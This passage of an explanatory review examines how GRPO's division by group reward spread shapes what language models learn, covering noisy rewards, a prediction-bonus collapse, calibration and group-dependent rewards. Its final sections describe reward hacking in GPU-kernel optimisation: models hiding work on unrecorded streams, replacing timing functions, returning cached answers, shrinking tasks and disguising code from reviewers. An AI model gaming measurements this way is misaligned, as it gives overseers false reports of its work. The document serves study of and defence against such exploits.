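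Win rates do even out uneven gaps between scores. If seven images have almost identical scores and an eighth is slightly ahead, the eighth gets an advantage of nearly 2.5. With win rates it gets 1.43, provided no two scores tie, and a wider winning margin doesn't increase that. This may be why the drift slowed. The comparison supports the claim that optimising for score differences caused the hacking, but it doesn't show how much the division contributed, because both methods divide by the group's spread.

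### When the differences are noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, did compare training with and without the division. Their argument for removing it treats each reward as true quality plus noise:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the grader's error, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that error. When the answers are about equally good, $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is small and most of the measured spread comes from the grader's error. Dividing by that spread gives the error the same weight as a real difference in quality on another prompt.

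For example, suppose the grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. Noise then makes up about 1% of the reward variance in the first group and 80% in the second. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the first group dominates, and noise accounts for about 2% of the two groups' combined squared advantages. Dividing by each group's standard deviation leaves the noise share within each group unchanged but weights the groups equally, so noise accounts for about 40% of the combined total.

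Li and colleagues tested this by training the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers to each. A reward model scored the answers. They either used that score alone or multiplied it by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others, in either wording or meaning. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers against a fixed set of competing answers.

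| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
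| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every result except one, where the 0.9-point difference is well within the margin of error. The consistency across three rewards is more convincing than any single row, since the Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of three or four points. The original model gave 5.28 distinct answers on the same test, so ordinary GRPO had removed more than half of its variety. When the reward was quality alone, removing the division restored only a little of that variety.

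These results show that the division can make a model worse when the reward is noisy, but they do not show reward hacking, which would require evidence that the training reward rose as the answers got worse. Li and colleagues also found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where an automatic check gave each answer 0 or 1. Such a reward has almost no noise, and if every answer fails, all the advantages are zero. Adding a small extra reward changes this, because the failed answers no longer have equal scores and their advantages are no longer all zero.

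### A bonus for predicting what happens next

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies the effects of adding such a reward. Wang, an independent researcher who was not involved in the image experiments, trained Qwen3 language models to act as agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent has up to 50 steps. It receives a reward of 10 for completing its task and 0 for failing, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action.

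An agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from, so designers often add a reward for smaller achievements along the way. In these experiments, the agent also had to predict a few features of its next observation at each step, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program checked the prediction and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent received a bonus for improving on its previous score:

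$$\text{bonus}_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ was normally 0.1. Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel and the bonuses sum to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, where $T$ is the last step. The total is therefore at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for completing the task.

The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe in 1999. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a fixed number, its potential, and rewards the agent for any increase and penalises it for any decrease. For a robot, the potential might rise as it nears its destination. The robot receives a bonus for each step forward and loses the same amount for each step back, so walking in a circle gains nothing. If the potential at the end of every episode is zero, all episodes that begin in the same state collect the same total bonus.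 The shaping bonus therefore cannot change which policy has the highest return.

That proof does not cover the prediction bonus because $\Phi$ scores the agent's own prediction and is not a fixed property of the state. The agent can raise $\Phi$ by learning to predict better or by staying where little changes. The proof also applies only to returns, and a bonus that is too small to matter in the return can still determine the whole update once advantages are normalised.

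### Why a smaller coefficient does not help

Consider a group in which every rollout fails. Rollout $i$ has a return of $R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$, where $C$ is the task reward they all share, $s_i$ is the total change in the prediction score, and $p_i$ is the total penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the mean removes $C$, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s}) - (p_i - \bar{p})}{\sigma_{\lambda s - p} + \epsilon}$$

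where $\epsilon$ is the floor. If the penalties hardly differ between rollouts and $\lambda\sigma_s$ is much larger than the floor, the denominator is approximately $\lambda\sigma_s$. The coefficient then cancels:

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Suppose four failed rollouts earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, and cutting the bonus coefficient to a tenth would leave them unchanged. If the rollout with no bonus had completed the task and earned 10, the advantages of the rollouts with bonuses of 0.02 and 0.06 would differ by only 0.008. Because all four failed, they differ by 1.55, about 190 times as much.

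Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample and normalised over all the steps of the four rollouts together, so a group held up to 200 values rather than four. An advantage can reach about 14 in a group of 200 values but only 1.5 in a group of four. The measured advantages reached between 5 and 9 in size, which normalising over four returns could not have produced. Pooling the steps also means that the small total over an episode does not keep the advantages small. A prediction score that rises and then falls adds nothing to the return, but it produces a large positive advantage at one step and a large negative one at another.

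Wang tested bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, showing no trend as the coefficient increased. Final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without the bonus.

The sweep matches the proof but does not confirm every step. The coefficient would also disappear from the advantages if differences in the penalty, rather than the bonus, dominated the group's spread. Wang did not record how much each contributed to the spread. Agents trained with the same penalty and no bonus never collapsed, which is better evidence against the penalty as the cause of collapse.

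### The agent in the dark room

The collapse took time. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate reached 34.4% at step 25, began to fall at around step 45, and was zero by step 85. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero at step 65, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached zero at step 30. All three ended with perfect prediction, episodes that ran to the 50-step limit, and no completed tasks.

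In all-fail groups, training favours whichever steps improved the prediction score, so the agent moves towards familiar surroundings. It then completes fewer tasks, which creates more all-fail groups and reinforces the shift. In two runs that recorded the proportion of all-fail groups, it rose to 100% and stayed there, at which point the task reward no longer had any influence.

Wang replayed 12 episodes from each of two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one collapsed and one healthy. The collapsed model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so it looked better behaved on that measure. The work's title refers to the old puzzle of why a mind that tries to minimise surprise, as some theories propose, doesn't retreat to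 a dark room where nothing happens.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on which reward one considers. Prediction accuracy rose while success fell, so accuracy on its own was a hacked proxy. But the agent's total reward also fell. An agent that completes half its tasks earns about 5 per episode from them, while perfect prediction can never add more than 0.1. The bonus rewards only improvement from step to step, so it is zero once accuracy stays at 100%. The collapsed policy is therefore much worse under the designer's own reward function. The fault lay in the update rule, which led the agent to this policy by magnifying differences between failures, rather than in a reward function that ranked the bad policy higher.

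### Removing only the division

The most informative run changed one setting, so that the algorithm did not divide by the group's standard deviation. It still subtracted the group's mean and gave the prediction bonus. The table compares this run with others of the 4-billion-parameter model. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the last column shows a separate test on 140 games.

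| Extra reward | Division | Success in late training | Success in 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction bonus | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction bonus | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| None | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction bonus, all-fail groups dropped | Yes | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random bonus with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% | – |

An agent trained with the bonus but without the division never collapsed, though it did no better than an agent trained with neither. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation that those groups caused it.

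The random bonus isolates the effect of noise from that of exploitation, because it varied as much as the prediction bonus but the agent could not influence it. Success fell by about 26 points, so magnified noise was harmful by itself, but the agent never became stuck at zero. A complete collapse seems to require a bonus the agent can learn to control, but such a bonus does not always cause one. The agent could also control a bonus for progress in prediction accuracy, which reduced success to 28.1% without a complete collapse.

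Removing the division after the collapse did not help. Wang resumed one collapsed run 70 steps after its success had first reached zero and trained it for another 50 steps without dividing. The largest advantages fell to about 0.1, but the agent completed no tasks in any of 11 checks. Because every rollout failed, the task reward could not help it recover. Slowly reducing the coefficient to zero also failed, because success had begun to decline while the coefficient was still about 0.07. A faster reduction that finished while success was still rising ended at 40.1% success.

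Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. Runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80, respectively. Three methods of computing advantages without dividing by a group's own spread did prevent it under the same bonus. One of them divides by the spread of the entire training batch instead. A fourth method, which regroups the steps but still divides by the spread within each group, did not prevent it.

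The failure also appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit for a near match. The bonus reduced the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0% with a small catalogue and from 29.2% to 0.5% with a large one. Removing the division brought the rate with the small catalogue back to 59.4%. WebShop does not produce groups in which every attempt scores zero, so the danger extends to any group in which the task reward varies less than the bonus.

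### How far to trust the result

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* is a single-author preprint. Wang registered predictions before the runs finished and reported those that failed, including one that the largest model would collapse last. But the experiments cover one family of models, one agent framework and one design of prediction bonus, at about a quarter of the usual training budget. Most of the runs that test the mechanism used a single random seed. Three ordinary runs that differed only in their seed ended between 39.1% and 51.6%, so the seed alone could explain a ten-point gap between methods, but the gap between 1% and about 50% is much too large for that.

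An agent can also end up in this condition without the division. Wang delivered the same information outside the reward, where GRPO did not normalise it, by training the agent directly to reproduce the correct description of its next observation. This did not harm the 4-billion-parameter model, which did at least as well when the descriptions were shuffled or meaningless, so their content was not what helped it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, one run with correct descriptions completed 85% of the test games, while two others fell to zero and stayed there.

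## How dividing by a group's spread changes what is learned

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which varies with the prompt and the sampled rollouts. This can change which policy training reaches, even when the grader makes no errors and the reward contains no small bonus. If GRPO instead divided every advantage by the same number, only the size of the updates would change, and a designer could undo the effect by adjusting the learning rate.

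### Groups of two

The effect is easiest to see with two rollouts per group. If their rewards differ by $d$, one is $d/2$ above the mean and the other is $d/2$ below it. The standard deviation is also $d/2$, so the advantages are +1 and −1 (+0.71 and −0.71 with the sample standard deviation) and depend only on which reward was larger, not on the size of $d$.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 4 on average. Rollouts are compared in pairs, and dividing by the pair's spread gives the larger reward an advantage of +1 and the smaller −1. If both rollouts choose the same option, their advantages cancel and the agent's preference doesn't change. If they choose different options, the sure reward is larger 60% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. Training therefore makes the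 sure option more likely, whatever the current mix, until the agent rarely gambles.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread makes training favour the gamble instead. The sure option's advantage is then 0.5 when the gamble fails and −4.5 when it succeeds, which averages −1.5.

An agent that starts with an even mix earns 2.5 on average at first and ends up earning about 1. The measured reward falls, as it did in the Dark Room experiments, so the fault is in the update rule and this is not strictly reward hacking.

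Here the agent favours the option that wins more often, which looks like the preference for steady rewards it would have under a Sharpe ratio. If the gamble paid only 1.1, with probability 0.6, it would win most mixed pairs even though its average was 0.66. These preferences can also be circular, which no ranking of the options by value could produce. Suppose option A always pays 3, option B pays 6 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise, and option C pays 4 with probability 0.55 and 1 otherwise. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time.

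Larger groups weaken the effect when there is only one prompt. In a very large group, the standard deviation hardly varies from one sample to the next, so GRPO divides every outcome by nearly the same number and favours the option with the higher mean. In a small group, the standard deviation is much larger when a gamble pays 10 than when every gamble fails. The division therefore shrinks the evidence in the gamble's favour more than the evidence against it. An exact calculation for this example gives the following thresholds:

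| Rollouts per group | Training favours the sure reward when the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| 2 | At any frequency |
| 4 | More than about 47% of the time |
| 8 | More than about 83% of the time |
| 16 | More than about 93% of the time |

If the agent starts with an even mix of the two choices, the average update favours the sure reward in groups of 2 and, barely, 4, and the gamble in groups of 8 and 16. But even in large groups, an agent that rarely gambles will learn to gamble less. When a group contains a single gamble, it has only two different rewards, so dividing by the spread gives the gamble an advantage of the same size whether it wins or loses. Because the gamble loses 60% of the time, its average advantage is negative.

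### Reliable rewards and unreliable ones

Language models often face a similar choice, because a designer may combine a hard-to-earn reward with an easy one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with two such rewards. One action always earns the easy reward, such as one for brevity. The other action attempts the hard reward, such as one for a correct answer, and sometimes fails. The paper proves that if the two rewards count equally, GRPO's average update leads to the reliable action from any starting policy.

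The division does not cause this result. When the two rewards count equally, the reliable action has the higher average total, so an algorithm that follows the average reward exactly also chooses it. Experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues support this. When they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, only for correct answers to mathematics problems, it solved 48% of the test problems within four attempts. After they added an equal reward for answers under 200 tokens, it solved 14% with the division and 17% without it. The model trained with the division had learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens.

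The division may matter more when the designer gives the easy reward a small weight. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9 and a short one earns 0.1. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the reward for brevity varies, and the division cancels the 0.1 just as it cancelled the coefficient of the prediction bonus. In one of *Multi-Reward Hacking*'s tests, the easy reward went to negative final answers, which were correct for only about 5% of problems. With a weight of 0.1, Qwen3-1.7B still ended up giving negative answers almost every time, while the larger Qwen3-4B did so only 4% of the time. The main comparison tested this weighting only with the division, so it does not show whether removing the division would have prevented the smaller model's behaviour.

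The same preference for frequent winners can favour an honest answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. A claim that the goal follows always earns $b$, even without a valid proof. When the goal does not follow, that claim is a bluff, and the honest answer must list everything that does follow. The honest answer earns $r$ only if a checker accepts the list, which happens with probability $p$. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, and the model's answers to other problems have no influence, training favours the honest attempt when $pr$ exceeds $b$.

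Bottman and Oblomkov sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems and found that the checker accepted 77% of the honest attempts. From these samples they calculated the average update for groups of eight. They predict that training with the division would favour honesty whenever $r$ exceeds $b$. If $b$ is 1 and $r$ is 1.1, it would favour honesty even though an honest attempt earns only 0.85 on average and a bluff always earns 1. On problems where every honest attempt succeeds, the rewards differ by just 0.1, but the division turns this gap into a large push towards honesty.

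They did not test this prediction, because they trained their models without the division. They report that Li, Woo and colleagues found a related shift in their two-reward model. In finite groups, normalisation moves the boundary between the options away from the point where their average rewards are equal. This shift favours the sure reward in the gambling example and the riskier attempt in the honesty example, so the division does not generally favour safe options.

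### More weight for very easy and very hard prompts

Larger groups reduce the influence of luck within a prompt, but the standard deviation still differs between prompts. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With only the mean subtracted, the average update follows $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

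$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit Thrampoulidis and colleagues with this large-group result and work out what happens in finite groups.

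The derivative shows how much a small improvement in the success rate $p$ counts. It is 2 when $p$ is 0.5, about 3.3 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 10 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. A small improvement therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt the model almost always fails or almost always solves as on one it solves half the time.

With a single prompt, this weighting cannot change which policy is best, because $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises whenever $p$ does. It can change the best policy when improving on one prompt means getting worse on another:

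| Policy | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 4.71 |
| Even | 85% | 85% | 85% | 4.69 |

If these were the only two policies, dividing by the group's spread would favour the uneven one, even though it gets fewer answers right. The average success rate and the arcsine objective are therefore a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

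According to Bay and Yearick, Liu and colleagues identified this weighting in 2025 and called it a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation or by the answer's length. Without the division by the standard deviation, the objective for right-or-wrong rewards is again the average success rate.

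Even with the extra weight, prompts with success rates near 50% can still get larger updates than extreme prompts. If a single parameter controls the log-odds of success on a prompt, the average update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. The division therefore reduces the ratio of the update at 50% success to the update at 1% from about 25 to about five.

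Small groups weaken the bias further. In groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate produces only wrong answers about two thirds of the time, and such a group has no effect on the policy. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update for this prompt is 54% of what it would be in a very large group. By their formula, dividing by the spread raises the prompt's weight relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate by a factor of about 1.3 in groups of eight, compared with 2.3 in very large groups. The factor for groups of eight cannot exceed about 1.4, however rare success becomes.

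Real training sets contain many extreme prompts. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. The division raised extreme prompts' share of the objective's gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simplified training run with 6,000 simulated prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The division gives the same extra weight to hard problems, which some designers may want, and to problems the model has almost mastered.

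### Forecasts that become too confident

The division has a much larger effect when every answer in a group is scored against the same random outcome. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

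Their first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a very simple model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of a large experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The model had to estimate the chance that disturbing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The table shows calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened. It also shows accuracy when a prediction above 50% counts as a "yes".

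| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR data | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |

On the artificial data, GRPO with the division learned to answer 99% for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1% for every category below it. The predictions were still on the correct side of 50%, so accuracy did not suffer, and checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by the group's standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated predictions in both tests.

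Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and half of the rollouts in a group predict 80% while the other half predict 90%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for predicting 80% | Reward for predicting 90% | Better prediction and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 80% | −0.22 | −0.11 | 90%, by 0.12 |
| It does not happen | 20% | −1.61 | −2.30 | 80%, by 0.69 |

Without the division, the prediction of 90% gains 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.09, on average and loses 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14, so training favours the accurate prediction. With the division, the gain and the loss become the same size, so training favours the prediction of 90%, which scores higher four times out of five. By the same reasoning, training then favours 95% over 90%, and so on up to 99%.

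A larger group does not help here, because all the forecasts in a group share one outcome. A group of a thousand split evenly between 80% and 90% would get the same advantages as a group of two with one forecast of each. In the gambling example, each rollout had its own luck, so a large group contained both wins and losses.

Real groups contain a wider range of predictions. Bereket and Leskovec found that the division caused little bias when the policy spread its predictions evenly over the available probabilities. As the predictions gather above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event does not happen than when it does. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward. This makes the policy more confident, which increases the difference in spread and strengthens the bias.

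The resulting policy scores worse on the reward it was trained with. Predicting 99% for an event with a true probability of 80% earns −0.93 on average, compared with −0.50 for predicting 80%.

### When the reward depends on the rest of the group

Some designers reward answers for being different from the others in their group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean already changes what the policy learns from such a reward. In a group of two, different answers earn the same diversity bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The bonus then does not encourage the policy to vary its answers, with or without dividing by the group's spread.

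They also calculated fixed points, the policies at which the average update is zero and training stops. In one test, a model chose between four answers worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and received a bonus equal to the fraction of its groupmates that chose differently. The policy with the highest average reward chooses the best answer about 54% of the time. The table shows how often GRPO's fixed points choose it, and the results of training the language model Qwen3.5-9B with division by the group's spread.

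| Rollouts per group | Fixed point without the division | Fixed point with the division | Trained model, with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% | – |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

The trained models finished within about one percentage point of the predictions, which is good evidence that dividing by the group's spread changes the final policy as well as how quickly training reaches it. The division moved the policy closer to the best one in groups of four and eight but made almost no difference in groups of three and six. Gao and colleagues found no closed formula for the shift, so a designer would have to calculate it separately for each reward and group size.

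In a more realistic test, dividing by the group's spread gave slightly worse results. Gao and colleagues trained the model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country, with a penalty for repeating other answers in the group. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.197. With four answers per group, GRPO reduced the error to 0.181 without the division but raised it to 0.207 with the division. With two answers per group, the error was about 0.5 either way, because the model almost always gave the most popular answer. Most of that increase came from the way GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so removing the division could not fix it.

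### The case for the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each prompt. A learning algorithm can safely take long steps where the slope of its objective changes slowly, but it may overshoot where the slope changes quickly. The rate of change is called the curvature. For right-or-wrong rewards with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most

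$$4X^2\,p(1-p)$$

where $X$ is a constant that depends on how the model represents its prompts and answers. Near 0 or 1, the success rate changes gently, so the policy can take longer steps.

The formula contains the variance, while GRPO divides by its square root, the standard deviation. Ge and colleagues explain this by considering the whole region the policy may cross during a step, since curvature that is low at the starting point can rise along the way. Within a region whose size is proportional to the standard deviation, the highest possible curvature is also proportional to the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation suits the whole step.

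Their proof gives GRPO a better guarantee of convergence than the same algorithm without the division when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. For right-or-wrong rewards, whose standard deviation is at most 0.5, this happens when many prompts are fairly easy or fairly hard. Both guarantees are worst-case bounds, so a better one does not prove that training will be faster.

Experiments give the theory some support. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using eight answers per prompt. By step 300, the version that divided by the group's spread led the version that didn't by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones. The lead later narrowed but did not disappear. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, three runs of each method showed no clear difference.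 This fits the theory, which predicts little benefit when the remaining prompts have similar success rates.

The proof also assumes that learning from one prompt has no effect on any other. Under that assumption, the difficulty bias can't change which policy is best, because improving on one prompt never makes the model worse at another. The weights affect only how quickly it improves on each one. Ge and colleagues found that the assumption nearly held at the start of training, but updates from different prompts overlapped more as training continued. As the overlap grows, the weights can have more influence on the final policy.

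To deal with this overlap, Ge and colleagues propose sampling prompts in proportion to their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt with half the spread twice the weight, but training selects that prompt half as often. The two effects cancel on average, so training optimises the ordinary success rate while keeping the adjusted step sizes. This version had a small lead in the three-run test with the larger model.

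The step-size argument is most convincing for tasks with an exact right-or-wrong check, where prompts vary in difficulty and conflict little with each other. Groups must also be large enough to estimate the standard deviation well, because the proof assumes that the algorithm knows it exactly. Under these conditions, the division mainly affects the speed of learning, and it may help. The proof does not cover payoffs of different sizes, forecasts that share a random outcome, or rewards that depend on other answers in the group. For forecasts, the evidence favours removing the division, because removing it nearly eliminated the calibration error without reducing accuracy.

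## Run time and length as denominators

The training software can calculate a standard deviation from the rewards it already has, but a run time must come from a clock. An agent that writes the program being timed may be able to change what the clock records.

When the reward is the speedup (a reference program's run time divided by the new program's), halving the recorded time doubles the reward, whether the program became twice as fast or the clock missed half of its work. If the clock misses a fraction $m$ of the work, and the time is spread evenly over the work, then

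$$\text{reported speedup} = \frac{\text{true speedup}}{1-m}$$

When the reward is inversely proportional to recorded run time, a timer that misses 90% of the run time multiplies the reward by 10, and one that misses 99% multiplies it by 100. The reward has no upper limit, because the recorded time can approach zero. Hardware limits how fast a program can run, so beyond some point only a false reading can raise the reward.

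A false reading also affects the correctly timed programs in the same GRPO group. Suppose three programs have true speedups of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, and a fourth appears to have a speedup of 100. After group normalisation, the fourth has an advantage of 1.50, while the others have −0.50, −0.50 and −0.49. Training discourages the program that is 50% faster almost as strongly as the one that is no faster at all.

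### Work outside the clock's view

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. The reward was the speedup, and each prompt included earlier programs with their speedups. The 250 tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark.

A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream. The model learned to write programs that ran some of their calculations on extra streams, so the timer could stop before the work was finished. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited this gap, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If that figure is an average over all the programs, and the other 168 averaged a 3-fold speedup, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold.

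According to Li and colleagues, the apparent gain was entirely artificial. They corrected the measurement by recording the end time only after every stream had finished. They also concluded that changing the prompt alone would not have been enough.

The final system had a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Li and colleagues also made other changes, including clipping unusually large rewards, so the drop from 18 cannot be attributed to the timing error alone. The mean still depends heavily on a few programs. The largest speedup was 120, and without it the mean would be about 2.65.

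Designers cannot identify false speedups by size alone, because a very large speedup can be genuine. One task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program did the full multiplication, zeros included. The model's program just multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, and ran 64 times faster.

Ordinary timing noise can also inflate a speedup. Suppose the new program and the reference both take one second, but the clock reads 0.5 seconds for the new program in half the runs and 1.5 seconds in the other half. The average reading is correct, but the speedups are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

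To reduce such noise, Li and colleagues gave each test its own processor and ran the two programs in random order for 30 minutes. They split the measurements into seven batches, discarded tests whose batches differed too much, and took the median of the batch averages. If a speedup exceeded 3, or was more than twice the previous record, they repeated the test on another processor. These precautions guard against random errors, but they would not have exposed the extra streams, because timing the program the same way on a second processor would leave out the same work.

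The model also found other ways to raise its score. Some programs returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness test used the answer, after the clock had stopped. Outside users discovered this exploit and reported it on GitHub. Other programs saved an earlier answer and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. The saved answer was wrong for the new input but occasionally close enough to pass. Others made the task smaller, for example by reducing the number of inputs in a batch.

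### False times and worse work

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) counted similar exploits at the chip maker NVIDIA in *SOL-ExecBench*. They gave 235 tasks to language-model agents, which wrote programs, submitted them for timing and built on the best solutions from earlier rounds. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The paper does not describe training the agents on these run times, so its results are evidence about searching for faster programs, not about reinforcement learning.

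| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions | Effect on the recorded time | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% | Real reduction, with less accurate work | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | False reading | Confirming that the functions are unchanged after the run |
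| Moving work to unrecorded streams | 100 | 2.5% | False reading | Banning extra streams and waiting for unfinished work |
| Saving an answer and returning it during timing | 67 | 1.6% | False reading | Copying inputs to new memory addresses |
| Other ways of hiding or skipping work | 29 | 0.7% | False reading | Counting active threads and repeating tests with random inputs |

The last row is the total minus the other four rows. The saved answers count as false readings because the clock timed only how long the program took to copy an answer it had calculated earlier.

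In the largest category, the programs finished sooner by calculating less accurately than the task required. Their run times were measured correctly, so a better clock would not catch them, and the designer has to check the output. A program that hides its work from the clock may still produce correct output, so catching it requires better timing.

Whether lower precision is reward hacking depends on how much accuracy the owner needs. Lin and colleagues allow it when the inputs and outputs have the same data type and the result stays within tight error limits, because some tasks do not need full precision. Reducing the size of the task, as some of the programs in *CUDA-L1* did, is harder to defend because part of the work is left undone, even if the run time is measured accurately.

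An exploit can be accidental. In one submission, the program recorded a sequence of operations so that it could replay them quickly, but the recording left out the main calculation. The first pass produced the correct output and passed the test. The timed replays skipped the calculation and finished almost instantly. An ordinary programming mistake could have caused this, and an agent that selected the fastest program would have preserved it.

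Lin and colleagues also used a language model to inspect submitted code for hidden work, and people reviewed any solution before it became a new baseline. Some submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which would have bypassed a review of the source code. Banning extra streams also excludes legitimate programs that use them, but Lin and colleagues accept this because the large calculations in language models usually gain little from extra streams.

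They also replaced the speedup with a score based on a hardware limit:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}}$$

$T_k$ is the program's recorded time, $T_b$ is the time of an already optimised baseline, and $T_{\text{SOL}}$ is an estimate of the shortest time the chip could take to do the same work. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching that estimated limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and the limit is 50 milliseconds, a program that takes 75 milliseconds scores 0.67.

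The score exceeds 1 if the recorded time is shorter than the limit. In the same example, a false reading of 10 milliseconds would give a score of 5, and a reading of zero would make the denominator zero. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect the program and the estimate. But a false reading of exactly 50 milliseconds would earn a perfect score without prompting an inspection, so the limit reduces the possible gain from cheating but doesn't remove it.

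### Dividing by the length of an answer

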